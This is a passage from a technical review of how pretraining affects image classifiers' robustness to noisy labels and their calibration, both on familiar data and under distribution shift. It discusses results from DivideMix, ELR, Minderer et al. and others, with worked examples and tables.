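Pretraining could also slow the memorization of wrong labels. Xue et al. (2022), in *Investigating Why Contrastive Learning Benefits Robustness Against Label Noise*, argue that contrastive pretraining does this. This method trains a network to give two views of the same image similar representations and different images dissimilar ones. They attribute the benefit to the low-rank structure of the network's Jacobian, the matrix that describes how its outputs respond to small changes in the weights. Roughly speaking, such changes then move the predictions for whole groups of similar images together, so the network cannot easily fit one mislabelled truck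 among many correctly labelled ones. Their result concerns the initial phase of fine-tuning, so it does not show that the protection lasts indefinitely.

### Why random errors leave the best guess unchanged

Suppose experimenters replace a share $s$ of the labels with random draws from all $K$ classes. If $C_{ij}$ is the probability that an image of class $i$ ends up with label $j$, then

$$C = (1-s)\,I + \frac{s}{K}\,\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$$

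where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$ is a matrix of ones. With ten classes and $s = 0.6$, a truck keeps its label with probability 0.4 + 0.06 = 0.46 and gets each of the nine other labels with probability 0.06. "Truck" is still by far the most common label for trucks. Someone who knew these frequencies would always guess correctly, and the same holds for any $s$ below 1.

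Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) call this property immunity in *Label Noise*. Under such noise, the classifier that makes the fewest errors on the noisy labels also makes the fewest on the true ones, so the harm comes from having a finite number of images and memorizing their individual labels.

Their theory also suggests why pretrained features help. If a classifier simply ignores the noise, its error exceeds the best possible by at most about

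$$\frac{1}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{V}{n}}$$

apart from logarithmic factors and an extra term for images whose labels the noise has made unusable. Here $n$ is the number of training images, $V$ measures how flexible the type of classifier is, and $\kappa$ is the fraction of the true class's lead over its rivals that survives the noise. In the example, $\kappa$ is (0.46 − 0.06)/(1 − 0) = 0.4, so the same guarantee takes $1/0.4^2$, or 6.25, times as many images as it would with correct labels.

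Another way to tighten the bound is to reduce $V$ by training a linear probe, which is far less flexible than a full network. This works only if the frozen features are good enough for a linear classifier. Zhu and colleagues trained a linear probe on self-supervised features without noise correction and reported state-of-the-art accuracy on CIFAR-N, a version of CIFAR with real annotators' mistakes.

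Classifiers lose their robustness to wrong labels when the mistakes are systematic. If more than half of all trucks are labeled "ship", the most common label is wrong, and adding more images labeled the same way will not help. Tests with asymmetric noise, which changes labels only to similar classes, therefore usually stop at a noise rate of 40%.

### The 2019 results

Hendrycks and colleagues measured test error at 11 noise strengths from $s = 0$ to $s = 1$ and reported the area under the curve, which is roughly the average error over all strengths. At $s = 1$ the labels carry no information, so a method without trusted labels should misclassify about 90% of CIFAR-10 images, with or without pretraining. That endpoint alone adds about 4.5 points to the area.

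They also tested two correction methods. Forward correction estimates the matrix $C$ from the noisy data, then trains a second network with a loss adjusted for it. Gold Loss Correction (GLC) estimates $C$ using some trusted, correctly labelled images. The table gives the area under the error curve in percent, so lower is better.

| Dataset and starting weights | No correction | Forward | GLC, 5% trusted | GLC, 10% trusted |
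|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random | 28.7 | 25.5 | 14.0 | 11.5 |
| CIFAR-10, pretrained | 15.9 | 15.7 | 7.2 | 6.4 |
| CIFAR-100, random | 55.4 | 52.6 | 46.8 | 38.9 |
| CIFAR-100, pretrained | 39.1 | 42.8 | 33.7 | 28.4 |

Pretraining lowered the error with every method on both datasets. It also helped more than doubling the amount of trusted data did. With 5% trusted labels, the pretrained network had a smaller area under the error curve than the network trained from scratch with 10%.

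Forward correction helped networks trained from scratch but not pretrained ones. On CIFAR-100 it made the pretrained network worse, from 39.1 to 42.8. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that researchers should test noise methods on pretrained networks, or they may develop methods that don't help those networks. However, fine-tuning with a correction method used a learning rate ten times as high as fine-tuning without one. The higher rate allows more memorization, which could explain some of the worse performance.

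The size of the gain also depended on the network. With an all-convolutional network, pretraining reduced the area on CIFAR-100 from 46.5 to 41.0, about a third of the Wide ResNet's improvement. When trained from scratch, the all-convolutional network was already much better than the Wide ResNet, so it had less room to improve.

Hendrycks and colleagues showed that longer training harmed a network trained from scratch with 60% label noise. Shorter training might be a substitute for pretraining, but they report no early-stopped baseline to test this.

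### Early stopping, ELR and DivideMix

In *DivideMix*, Li, Socher and Hoi (2020) report results for such a baseline. They trained an 18-layer ResNet from scratch on CIFAR-10 and recorded its accuracy at the best epoch and averaged over the last ten. They chose the best epoch by test accuracy, which somewhat overstates how well early stopping works. Their label noise follows the matrix above.

| Training from scratch, CIFAR-10 | $s$ = 20% | 50% | 80% | 90% |
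|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, last epochs | 82.7% | 57.9% | 26.1% | 16.8% |
| Cross-entropy, best epoch | 86.8% | 79.4% | 62.9% | 42.7% |
| DivideMix, last epochs | 95.7% | 94.4% | 92.9% | 75.4% |

At 80% noise, stopping training at the best epoch more than doubles the accuracy, but it does not seem to match pretraining. If we join the best-epoch error rates with straight lines and assume 5% error without noise and 90% with random labels, the area under the curve is about 28. That is close to the 28.7 reported in 2019 for the network trained from scratch and far above the 15.9 for the pretrained network. The architectures and schedules differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that early stopping explains less of the gain here than it did for adversarial images.

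Early-learning regularization (ELR), the method of Liu and colleagues, tries to hold the network in its early phase while training continues. It adds a term to the cross-entropy:

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\bigl(1 - \langle p_i, t_i\rangle\bigr)$$

Here $t_i$ is a running average of the network's past predictions for image $i$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the term. The loss falls when the current prediction $p_i$ agrees with that average. For a truck labelled as a ship, the average still favours "truck", so the new term counteracts the wrong label's influence on training. The term also maintains the influence of correctly labelled images, which would otherwise fade. At 80% noise on CIFAR-10, ELR raised accuracy from 53.8% to 73.9%, and a different learning-rate schedule raised it to 80.7%. ELR+, which adds a second network, weight averaging and training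 on blended images, reached 91.1%.

DivideMix instead tries to find the wrong labels:

1. Two networks warm up for 10 epochs on all the CIFAR-10 labels, or 30 epochs on CIFAR-100.
2. Each network computes its loss on every training image. Correctly labelled images tend to have lower losses, so a mixture of two bell curves fitted to the losses gives the probability that each label is right.
3. The algorithm discards the labels that are probably wrong but keeps the images, and the two networks together guess new labels for them.
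4. Each network trains on the division made by the other, so that it is less likely to reinforce its own mistakes.

At 80% noise, DivideMix reached 93.2% accuracy at its best epoch and averaged 92.9% over the last ten, with no outside images. By the same rough calculation as before, its area under the error curve is about 12 on CIFAR-10 and 36 on CIFAR-100, compared with 15.9 and 39.1 for the pretrained networks of 2019. So a better training method again overtook pretraining within a year, although it trains two networks for 300 epochs, while the 2019 networks needed only ten epochs of fine-tuning.

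Results at "80% noise" are not always comparable. In the tests above, a random replacement can be the true label, so 28% of CIFAR-10 labels remain correct. Some experiments allow only wrong replacements, which leaves 20% correct and corresponds to $s \approx 0.89$ in the matrix. Under that rule, DivideMix reached only 79.8% accuracy.

### Pretraining on the mislabelled images themselves

DivideMix's warm-up has to teach the network useful features before the network starts memorizing wrong labels. It does this badly at $s = 0.9$, where only 19% of CIFAR-10 labels are correct. *Contrast to Divide* (Zheltonozhskii, Baskin and colleagues) therefore first pretrains the network on the same training images with SimCLR, a contrastive self-supervised method that uses no labels and so cannot be affected by wrong ones. After 1,000 epochs of pretraining, it runs DivideMix or ELR+ as usual.

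Adding pretraining to DivideMix raised final accuracy on CIFAR-10 only slightly at 80% noise, from 92.9% to 94.3%. At 90% noise, it raised accuracy from 75.4% to 93.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 31.0% to 58.5% on CIFAR-100. Pretraining therefore still helps one of the strongest from-scratch methods, but mostly when nearly all labels are random.

Pretraining can greatly improve accuracy when training labels are noisy, even without noise correction. Zheltonozhskii and colleagues pretrained a network with SimCLR, then trained it on blended images with ordinary cross-entropy and no noise correction. Its final accuracy was 90.8% with 80% label noise and 85.8% with 90% noise. In the DivideMix experiments, a network trained from scratch on blended images peaked at 71.6% and 52.2% at the same noise levels. The pretrained network was deeper, but the extra depth is unlikely to explain differences of 19 and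 34 points.

In *Pre-Train To Gain* (2025, revised 2026), Szczecina, Pellegrino and Fieguth tested self-supervised pretraining without any method for handling label noise or blended images. They pretrained an 18-layer ResNet on the target images for 100 epochs, then fine-tuned it on the noisy labels for 10. For comparison, they trained a baseline from random weights for 10 epochs and fine-tuned a network that started from ImageNet weights. When they replaced a label to add noise, the new label was always wrong. The table gives average accuracy on CIFAR-10 over five runs, with SimCLR as the self-supervised method.

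| Wrong labels | From scratch | ImageNet weights | Self-supervised on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83.3% | 89.4% | 88.6% |
| 20% | 80.4% | 87.3% | 86.5% |
| 40% | 73.0% | 81.9% | 82.8% |
| 60% | 59.5% | 74.0% | 77.5% |
| 80% | 27.3% | 33.7% | 57.2% |

ImageNet weights were slightly better than self-supervised pretraining when few labels were wrong, but much worse when many were. In the results from Szczecina and colleagues, the advantage of ImageNet weights over training from scratch was largest at 60% label noise, at 14.5 points. This does not support their statement that the weights offer "little to no advantage" as noise increases. At 80% noise the advantage was 6.4 points, but accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of 7.2.

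The poor result for ImageNet weights at 80% may depend on the setup. The network had a smaller first filter than the standard ImageNet ResNet, so the weights may not have carried over fully. Fine-tuning also used the Adam optimizer at a learning rate of 0.001, which usually moves the weights much further than ordinary gradient descent at the same rate.

A bigger problem is that the baseline was trained only briefly. Szczecina and colleagues chose 10 epochs because overfitting began at about that point on clean data. But the resulting network reached only 83.3% accuracy with correct labels, while the normally trained 2019 network, which was larger, reached 96.0%. Part of the gain from pretraining therefore comes from more training. Self-supervised pretraining added 5.4 points on CIFAR-10 even with correct labels, a gain unrelated to noise robustness. With 80% noise under the same rule, DivideMix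 reached 79.8% from scratch, compared with 57.2% for the self-supervised network.

They partly addressed this by extending the supervised stage to 100 epochs on CIFAR-100 with 60% wrong labels, after 25 epochs of SimCLR. The from-scratch network took longer to peak and then overfitted rapidly, while the pretrained network reached a higher accuracy and declined more slowly. Extra epochs did not close the gap, and the slower decline fits the idea that pretrained features delay memorization. Both networks still overfitted, so pretraining does not remove the need for early stopping.

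On CIFAR-100, Barlow Twins, a self-supervised method that does not contrast different images, did better than SimCLR. At 80% noise, its accuracy was 30.9%, compared with 23.0% for SimCLR and 9.7% for training from scratch. The pretrained networks were also better at finding the wrong labels in both CIFAR datasets. At 40% noise on CIFAR-10, a program that flags labels to which the network assigns a low probability had an F1 score (a combined measure of missed errors and false alarms) of 0.90 with SimCLR and 0.85 with training from scratch.

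### Mistakes by human annotators

The gains were smaller when the wrong labels came from real labeling mistakes. Szczecina and colleagues repeated the comparison on CIFAR-N with 50 epochs of SimCLR pretraining. On CIFAR-10, pretraining raised accuracy from 81.1% to 85.5% with about 10% wrong labels and from 72.7% to 78.7% with about 40%. On CIFAR-100, with about 40% wrong labels, it raised accuracy from 43.9% to 47.6%.

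These gains of 4.4, 6.0 and 3.7 points are about as large as the gains with correct labels, which were 5.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.2 on CIFAR-100. So pretraining improved the classifiers, but there is little sign that it made them more tolerant of human labeling mistakes. People tend to confuse images that look alike, and features that place similar images close together may protect less against such mistakes than against random ones.

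Clothing1M is a larger test, with a million shopping images in 14 classes. Its labels were taken from the surrounding text, and about 40% are wrong. Szczecina and colleagues found that 20 epochs of self-supervised pretraining on its images were enough to beat ImageNet weights, which suggests that the amount of target data matters. Contrast to Divide reached 74.6% accuracy on Clothing1M without outside images, nearly matching the 74.8% that ELR+ reached with ImageNet weights.

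Most published methods for Clothing1M start from ImageNet weights, so results on it show how much noise correction adds to pretraining. In the DivideMix comparison, plain fine-tuning reached 69.2% accuracy, Forward correction 69.8% and DivideMix 74.8%. The small gain from Forward correction agrees with the 2019 finding that it does little for a pretrained network, but the larger gain from DivideMix shows that better correction methods can still help.

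In *Camera trap classification with deep learning under ground truth uncertainty*, Hockerts, Stewart and colleagues (2026) trained 50-layer ResNets on wildlife photographs from Kenya that volunteers had labelled. They required 100%, 90% or 66% of the volunteers to agree on a label before accepting it, and tested the networks against an expert's labels. A lower threshold lets in more wrong labels but also more of the difficult photographs. Starting from ImageNet weights improved accuracy at every threshold and every level of difficulty. The best network used these weights with the 66% threshold, so the added difficult photographs helped more than the added wrong labels hurt. Without pretraining, lowering the threshold helped only on harder test images, and accuracy on elephants fell.

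All these networks trained until they fitted 97% of the training labels, so the pretrained ones' advantage cannot come from stopping before they fitted the data, as it might have for the networks of 2019. But with only 700 training images per species, pretraining would probably have helped even if every label had been right. Hockerts and colleagues did not add label errors to an otherwise identical set of images, so the experiment cannot separate tolerance of wrong labels from the ordinary benefit of pretraining when the training set is small.

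### Foundation models

Szczecina and colleagues also tested DINOv2 weights on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images for classifying land use. When 40% of the labels were wrong, accuracy fell from 96.8% to 92.9% with full fine-tuning and from 94.4% to 92.6% with linear probing. Linear probing lost about half as much, as one would expect if a less flexible classifier has less capacity to memorize wrong labels. A transformer trained from scratch fell from 90.0% to 83.2%. Self-supervised pretraining on the target images again gave the best results, 97.6% with correct labels and 96.2% with 40% wrong.

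CLIP, by contrast, can classify images before any training on the target data. Its predictions may be confident and correct from the start, in which case there is no early phase when all images contribute about equally to the gradient. *Intrinsic Gradient Suppression for Label-Noise Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that wrong labels then produce disproportionately large gradients, which overwrite CLIP's pretrained knowledge.

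The paper studies prompt tuning, which adjusts the class descriptions without changing CLIP's weights. It applies the softmax twice, which shrinks the gradient wherever CLIP is already confident, so a wrong label that contradicts a confident prediction has little effect. But a correct label has equally little effect where CLIP is confidently wrong.

Other recent work compares pretrained models only with each other. *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) compares ImageNet, DINOv2 and DINOv3 weights when up to 40% of the positive findings on chest X-rays are flipped to negative. Because the comparison includes no network trained from scratch, it can rank the starting weights but cannot measure the benefit of pretraining.

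### Unequal classes

Hendrycks and colleagues also trained on versions of CIFAR in which some classes had up to 20 times as many images as others. In the most unequal CIFAR-10 setting, the error rate was 23.7% from scratch and 8.0% with pretraining. SMOTE, which creates extra examples of rare classes by interpolating between existing ones, reached 19.7%. On CIFAR-100, the error rate was 69.7% from scratch, 37.8% with pretraining and 57.4% with SMOTE. Going from the mildest to the most unequal setting raised the CIFAR-10 error by 7.9 points from scratch and 0.8 points with pretraining. However, the more unequal settings also contain fewer images in total, so some of this difference arises because pretraining helps when data are scarce. Pretraining also does not remove the effect of imbalance. Hockerts and colleagues gave ImageNet-pretrained networks all the available wildlife photographs instead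 of 700 per species. Accuracy rose for common species such as impala but fell for rare ones such as warthog, typically by 5 to 10 points, even though no species had lost a substantial number of distinct images.

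## Calibration on familiar data

Training for too long can also harm a network whose training labels are all correct. Its accuracy on new images from the same source may hold steady while its confidence keeps rising, which makes it overconfident. Hendrycks and colleagues found much less overconfidence in pretrained networks. But pretraining takes much more compute than corrections such as temperature scaling, so the finding matters most if the gain remains after those corrections are applied.

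### How confidence outgrows accuracy

With two classes, the cross-entropy for a training image depends only on its margin $m$, the logit of the correct class minus the logit of the other:

$$L = \log(1 + e^{-m})$$

Multiplying all logits by a factor $c$ turns the margin into $cm$, and the loss then changes with $c$ at the rate

$$\frac{dL}{dc} = -\frac{m}{1+e^{cm}}$$

This rate is negative for every correctly classified image, because the margin is positive. So once a network classifies all its training images correctly, larger logits lower the training loss without changing the predictions, however large the logits already are.

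Suppose a cat-and-dog classifier gives every training image a margin of 2. On 100 new images its two logits also differ by 2, but it gets 88 right and 12 wrong. The table shows what happens as the logits grow.

| Logits multiplied by | Training loss | Confidence | Test accuracy | Calibration error | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.127 | 88.1% | 88% | 0.1 points | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.018 | 98.2% | 88% | 10.2 points | 0.50 |
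| 4 | 0.0003 | 99.97% | 88% | 12.0 points | 0.96 |

Doubling the logits removes most of the training loss but makes an almost perfectly calibrated classifier overconfident by 10 points. The test loss rises because the loss on the 12 mistakes increases more than the loss on the 88 correct answers decreases.

Real training changes the features as well as the scale of the logits, but it follows a similar course. *Calibration in Deep Learning* (Wang, 2023) describes how training continues to push the probabilities towards 0 and 1 after the classification error has reached its minimum. The loss on test data then starts to rise, and the network becomes overconfident. This affects large networks with little training data most.

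### A short schedule or better features

The 2019 fine-tuning may have limited the growth of the logits simply because it was short and used a low learning rate. Training can stop that early because a pretrained network's features already roughly separate the classes, so the network reaches high accuracy while its logits are still small. If this is the whole explanation, longer fine-tuning would eventually make the pretrained network overconfident too.

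Another possibility is that the pretrained features themselves give better confidence estimates. A new photograph of a truck might then lie about as far from the class boundary as the training photographs do, so a given margin would be equally trustworthy on both. This advantage could survive temperature scaling, because a single temperature cannot correct a classifier that is too confident about some images and not confident enough about others.

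Linear probes help to separate these explanations because they leave the features unchanged. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 16 frozen encoders for four satellite and aerial image tasks. One encoder used random convolutional filters without pretraining. The table gives averages over the four tasks on uncorrupted test images.

| Frozen features | Accuracy | ECE |
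|---|---|---|
| Pretrained on satellite or aerial images | 84.7% | 0.034 |
| Pretrained on ordinary photographs | 83.9% | 0.038 |
| Random filters | 73.9% | 0.039 |

Pretraining added about 10 points of accuracy but barely changed calibration. The type of classifier on top of the network mattered more. When Lehmann and colleagues replaced the linear layer with a Gaussian process, which averages over many possible functions, the expected calibration error rose from about 0.036 to 0.108 at comparable accuracy.

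These results are evidence against the idea that pretrained features are inherently better calibrated, but they don't settle the question for full fine-tuning. The probes used a penalty on large weights, which keeps the logits small regardless of the features. Random filters also differ from a network trained from scratch, whose features adapt to the training images and can overfit them.

Some evidence suggests that the choice of features also matters. *Uncertainty of Vision Medical Foundation Models* (2026) reports that supervised ImageNet-21K pretraining generally led to higher uncertainty on medical images than self-supervised pretraining did, even with linear probing. Temperature scaling and label smoothing did not consistently close the gap. However, the comparison is between two kinds of pretraining, so it does not show an advantage over training from scratch. *Preserving Pre-trained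 Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models* (2023) argues that language models tend to lose the calibration they had when filling in hidden words once they are fully fine-tuned.

### The 2019 measurements

Hendrycks and colleagues measured the RMS calibration error and a mean absolute error, which has the same form as the ECE. All values are percentages.

| Error and starting weights | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
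|---|---|---|---|
| RMS, random | 6.4 | 13.3 | 8.5 |
| RMS, pretrained | 2.9 | 3.6 | 4.2 |
| Mean absolute, random | 2.9 | 10.3 | 7.0 |
| Mean absolute, pretrained | 1.2 | 2.5 | 2.9 |

Pretraining cut both errors by more than half on every dataset, and by most on CIFAR-100, which has only 500 training images per class.

Without the networks' accuracies, it is hard to tell how much of this improvement comes from a change in confidence. If a network is overconfident throughout, its mean absolute calibration error is its mean confidence minus its accuracy. At the same confidence, an extra 1.7 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 or 7.8 points on CIFAR-100 would therefore explain the whole improvement. A gain of 7.8 points is large, but pretraining lowered the CIFAR-100 error rate by 13.5 points in the experiment with the least class imbalance, though that experiment used fewer training images.

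Chance error also affects the comparison. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* derives its effect on the squared gap in a bin of $n$ predictions:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{measured gap}^2] = \text{true gap}^2 + \frac{\text{Var}(C - A)}{n}$$

Here $C$ is the confidence and $A$ is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. With the bins of 100 predictions used in 2019, a perfectly calibrated classifier that always had a confidence of 0.85 would have an RMS error of about 3.6%, the same as the pretrained network on CIFAR-100. That network may therefore have had very little real calibration error. The from-scratch network's 13.3% is far too large to be chance, since subtracting the same noise in quadrature leaves 12.8%.

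Hendrycks and colleagues also combined pretraining with temperature scaling on Tiny ImageNet, fitting the temperature on a held-out tenth of the training data. The RMS error fell from 4.15% to 3.55%. The improvement may have been small because little overconfidence was left to correct.

A fair comparison needs the from-scratch network's calibration error with its own fitted temperature, which neither the paper nor its supplement includes. Hendrycks and colleagues objected that temperature scaling needs extra data and a lot of computation. The objection about data has some merit, because the held-out images can't be used for training, but fitting a temperature takes almost no computation.

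### The same remedies for networks trained from scratch

Guo and colleagues used temperature scaling to cut the ECE of a CIFAR-100 network from 16.5% to 1.3% without any pretraining. Pretraining cut the mean absolute error of the 2019 network from 10.3% to 2.5%. The networks differ, and Guo and colleagues used wider bins, which hide more real error but add less error from chance. Even so, temperature scaling alone might well have removed most of the 2019 gap on CIFAR-100.

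Early stopping could work too, but only with the right stopping rule. In the cats-and-dogs example, held-out loss is lowest at the original scale, so stopping there would keep the classifier calibrated. Held-out accuracy is 88% at every scale, so it can't be used to decide when to stop. Hendrycks and colleagues don't report results for a network trained from scratch and stopped at its lowest held-out loss.

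Label smoothing changes the training targets instead. With $K$ classes and strength $\lambda$, the target for each class becomes

$$\tilde{y}_k = (1-\lambda)\,y_k + \frac{\lambda}{K}$$

In the two-class example with $\lambda = 0.1$, the targets are 0.95 and 0.05. The loss is lowest at a logit margin of $\log(0.95/0.05)$, about 2.9, and rises beyond that. This stops the logits from growing without limit, but confidence settles near 95%, still 7 points above the accuracy. Someone also has to choose $\lambda$ before knowing how accurate the network will be.

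*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* tested label smoothing by training EfficientNet-B4, a convolutional network, on ImageNet with different amounts of smoothing. Before temperature scaling, the smoothed networks had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE). After each network received its own temperature, the one trained without smoothing had the lowest ECE. So label smoothing mostly does what temperature scaling does, but less precisely, and is useful mainly when there are no held-out labels for fitting a temperature.

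Changing the loss, like pretraining, can lower calibration error while hardly affecting accuracy. Wang tested focal loss, which gives less weight to images the network already classifies confidently. On a two-class task, it produced a better calibrated classifier than cross-entropy did, with accuracies of 83.4% and 83.8%, respectively.

### Pretraining, size and architecture on ImageNet

In 2021, Minderer and colleagues at Google made the most systematic attempt to separate pretraining from other causes of good calibration, in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. They compared these families of image classifiers:

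| Family | Type of network | Source of training besides ImageNet labels |
|---|---|---|
| ViT | Transformer | Large labelled image sets |
| MLP-Mixer | Neither convolution nor attention | Large labelled image sets |
| BiT | Convolutional (ResNet) | Large labelled image sets |
| ResNeXt-WSL | Convolutional | Images with social media hashtags |
| SimCLR | Convolutional (ResNet) | Contrastive pretraining without labels |
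| CLIP | Convolutional or transformer | Images paired with text |
| AlexNet | Early convolutional network | None |

Minderer and colleagues also included EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, a convolutional family trained with label smoothing. CLIP classified ImageNet images zero-shot, while the other networks had been trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet. They fitted temperatures on 10,000 validation images and measured calibration on the other 40,000, using 100 bins with equal numbers of images.

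Before temperature scaling, ViT, MLP-Mixer and BiT were accurate and well calibrated compared with older networks, and their results overlapped. After scaling, ViT and MLP-Mixer were better calibrated than BiT at a given accuracy, and BiT was better calibrated than SimCLR and ResNeXt-WSL. BiT's results after scaling also agreed with those of Guo and colleagues for ResNets trained on ImageNet alone, so BiT's apparent advantage over those ResNets had come from its average level of confidence.

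Minderer and colleagues then varied the pretraining data for BiT. The table gives the ECE after fine-tuning on ImageNet and temperature scaling.

| BiT network | ImageNet-1K, 1.3 million images | ImageNet-21K, 12.8 million | JFT, 300 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 layers | 0.0185 | 0.0182 | 0.0185 |
| 101 layers, triple width | 0.0272 | 0.0311 | 0.0236 |

The networks in the first column were pretrained and fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K, so they saw no outside images and can serve as a from-scratch baseline, although Minderer and colleagues do not present them that way. Pretraining on more than 200 times as many images made no difference to the smaller network's ECE and had no consistent effect on the larger one's. With these bins, chance alone would give a perfectly calibrated network an ECE of roughly 0.01, so small benefits could go undetected, though a large one would have shown.

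Models pretrained on those three datasets also differed in amount of training, so Minderer and colleagues varied one factor at a time. They pretrained BiT on subsets of ImageNet-21K and JFT for a fixed number of steps, then varied the number of steps on a fixed dataset. The number of images had no consistent effect on calibration. Longer pretraining improved accuracy but made calibration slightly worse. For the larger BiT network, the error rate fell from 23.2% to 17.6% while the ECE rose from 0.019 to 0.028.

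Network size had a similar effect within most families. The larger of two ViT networks had a lower error rate than the smaller (11.8% versus 19.4%) but a higher ECE (0.017 versus 0.010). No BiT network matched ViT's combination of accuracy and calibration, whatever its size or pretraining.

Minderer and colleagues concluded, largely by elimination, that architecture was probably a major cause of the differences between families, since size and pretraining could not fully explain them. But the families also differ in their training recipes, and no experiment changed the architecture while holding the recipe fixed. Results from later networks make the role of architecture less clear. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that the convolutional ConvNeXt, like transformers, is underconfident on familiar data, although recalibration corrects this on such data.

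Minderer and colleagues found that ViT and MLP-Mixer lost calibration more slowly under distribution shift than other families, and that larger networks usually kept their calibration better than smaller ones. *An Empirical Study of Pre-trained Model Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization and Calibration* (2023) found better calibration with larger pretraining datasets, but measured this on unfamiliar domains.

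Temperature scaling can also change which pretraining method gives the best calibration. In *How Well Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?* (2020), supervised pretraining was best after full fine-tuning, but two self-supervised methods, DeepCluster-v2 and SwAV, were better calibrated than it once every network had a fitted temperature.

### How much accuracy matters

Accuracy can distort calibration comparisons even after temperature scaling. More accurate networks have less chance error in each bin, so small bins make them look better calibrated. Among the BiT networks, the more accurate ones looked better calibrated with some bin counts and worse with others. A pretrained network is often the more accurate one, so any calibration advantage it shows should hold with both coarse and fine bins.

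Minderer and colleagues also asked whether accuracy or calibration matters more in practice. They considered a user who can reject uncertain predictions for a fixed penalty, as a clinic might do by sending difficult scans to a doctor. They compared a large BiT network with a smaller one that had an error rate 8 points higher but an ECE 0.009 lower. When the user rejected up to 70% of predictions, the more accurate network had the lower total penalty. For such a user, an accuracy gain of several points from pretraining would probably matter more than a calibration gain of this size.

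### Both starts after recalibration

Roschewitz and colleagues provide the best recent evidence that pretraining still helps after recalibration. They found that fine-tuned foundation models were better calibrated than networks trained from scratch, on unshifted as well as shifted data, whichever recalibration method they used. For each from-scratch network, they kept the version with the best validation accuracy, so the gap was not simply due to overtraining. However, the foundation models also classified more accurately, and most of the from-scratch architectures were convolutional, so pretraining was not the only difference.

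This result and the BiT experiments may both be right. ImageNet supplies well over a million labelled target images, while most of the datasets used by Roschewitz and colleagues have far fewer. Pretraining could improve calibration when target data are scarce and stop mattering when they are plentiful, as it did for detection accuracy on COCO. It would not eliminate poor calibration when data are scarce, though, since Lehmann and colleagues found that calibration was worst when they trained their probes on only 1% of the available data, even with pretrained encoders. A direct test would train both kinds of network on increasing amounts of the same target data and fit a separate temperature for each network.

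## Calibration when the test data shift

A classifier's calibration on held-out images is a reliable guide only to its calibration on similar images. In use, it may be given photographs from a new camera, hospital or country, and its accuracy usually drops. It stays calibrated only if its confidence drops by the same amount, but in most networks confidence drops far less. Pretraining might narrow this gap by preserving accuracy, or by making confidence fall more on unfamiliar images.

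### Accuracy falls faster than confidence

For a classifier tested on familiar data and then on shifted data, let

$$\Delta_{\text{acc}} = \text{acc}_{\text{familiar}} - \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{conf}} = \text{conf}_{\text{familiar}} - \text{conf}_{\text{shifted}}$$

be its losses of accuracy and of mean confidence. If it is overconfident throughout, so that its ECE is its mean confidence minus its accuracy, the shift raises the ECE by

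$$\text{ECE}_{\text{shifted}} - \text{ECE}_{\text{familiar}} = \Delta_{\text{acc}} - \Delta_{\text{conf}}$$

This rise is the calibration gap.

The cat-and-dog classifier from the previous section has 88% confidence and 88% accuracy on clear photographs. Suppose that in fog the margin between its logits shrinks only from 2 to 1.8, so its confidence is still 86%, but the classifier gets only 70 of 100 photographs right. Accuracy has fallen by 18 percentage points and confidence by 2, so an almost perfectly calibrated classifier has become overconfident by 16 points.

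Confidence falls less than accuracy on shifted images because the cross-entropy loss is computed only on the training images. It penalizes confident mistakes on those images but does not constrain the logits for foggy ones. Softmax confidence also depends on the gaps between logits, not on how closely an image resembles the training set. A dog in fog may therefore be confidently classified as a cat if its outline produces a large "cat" logit.

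A temperature of 2.1 would calibrate the classifier in fog by lowering its confidence to 70%, but on clear photographs it would cut confidence to 72% and make the classifier underconfident by 16 points. The best temperature for clear photographs is 1, so fitting on them would not give the value needed in fog. Fitting on clean images can also fail for frozen pretrained encoders. Lehmann and colleagues found that a temperature fitted on clean satellite images left the ECE under simulated cloud unchanged at 0.40.

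*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) estimates a classifier's accuracy on unlabelled shifted images, using CLIP as an outside reference. The method adjusts CLIP's temperature on those images until its confidence is on the same scale as the classifier's. It then blends the two sets of predictions and estimates accuracy from the classifier's agreement with the blend. The estimated error rate was off by 6.5 points on average, compared with 6.7 for the best method that relied on the classifier alone. Estimates this accurate would be enough to notice the fog in the example, but not to correct a gap of a few points.

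### Ensembles of networks trained from scratch

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, made the first large comparison of uncertainty methods under shift, as far as they knew. They trained a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs and a 50-layer one on ImageNet for 90, both from random weights. They tested both networks on images distorted in 16 ways, such as by blurring, at five intensities each. Accuracy and calibration got worse with every method as the intensity rose. Temperature scaling worked well under mild distortion, but its ECE rose sharply under strong distortion. It was still better than no correction on images, but on advertising data with scrambled categories it gave a worse Brier score than the uncorrected network.

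For CIFAR-10, Ovadia and colleagues tuned the baselines' training settings to minimize held-out cross-entropy rather than to maximize accuracy. Even this careful training on unshifted data was not enough to keep the networks calibrated under shift.

The most reliable method was the deep ensemble, which averages the probabilities from several networks trained on the same data from different random initial weights. Suppose three networks give a foggy photograph probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40 for "cat". The ensemble's confidence is 0.75, lower than that of the two nearly certain networks. On a clear photograph, the three would probably agree and the average would stay high. Disagreement between the networks thus lowers confidence selectively on difficult images, which a single temperature cannot do.

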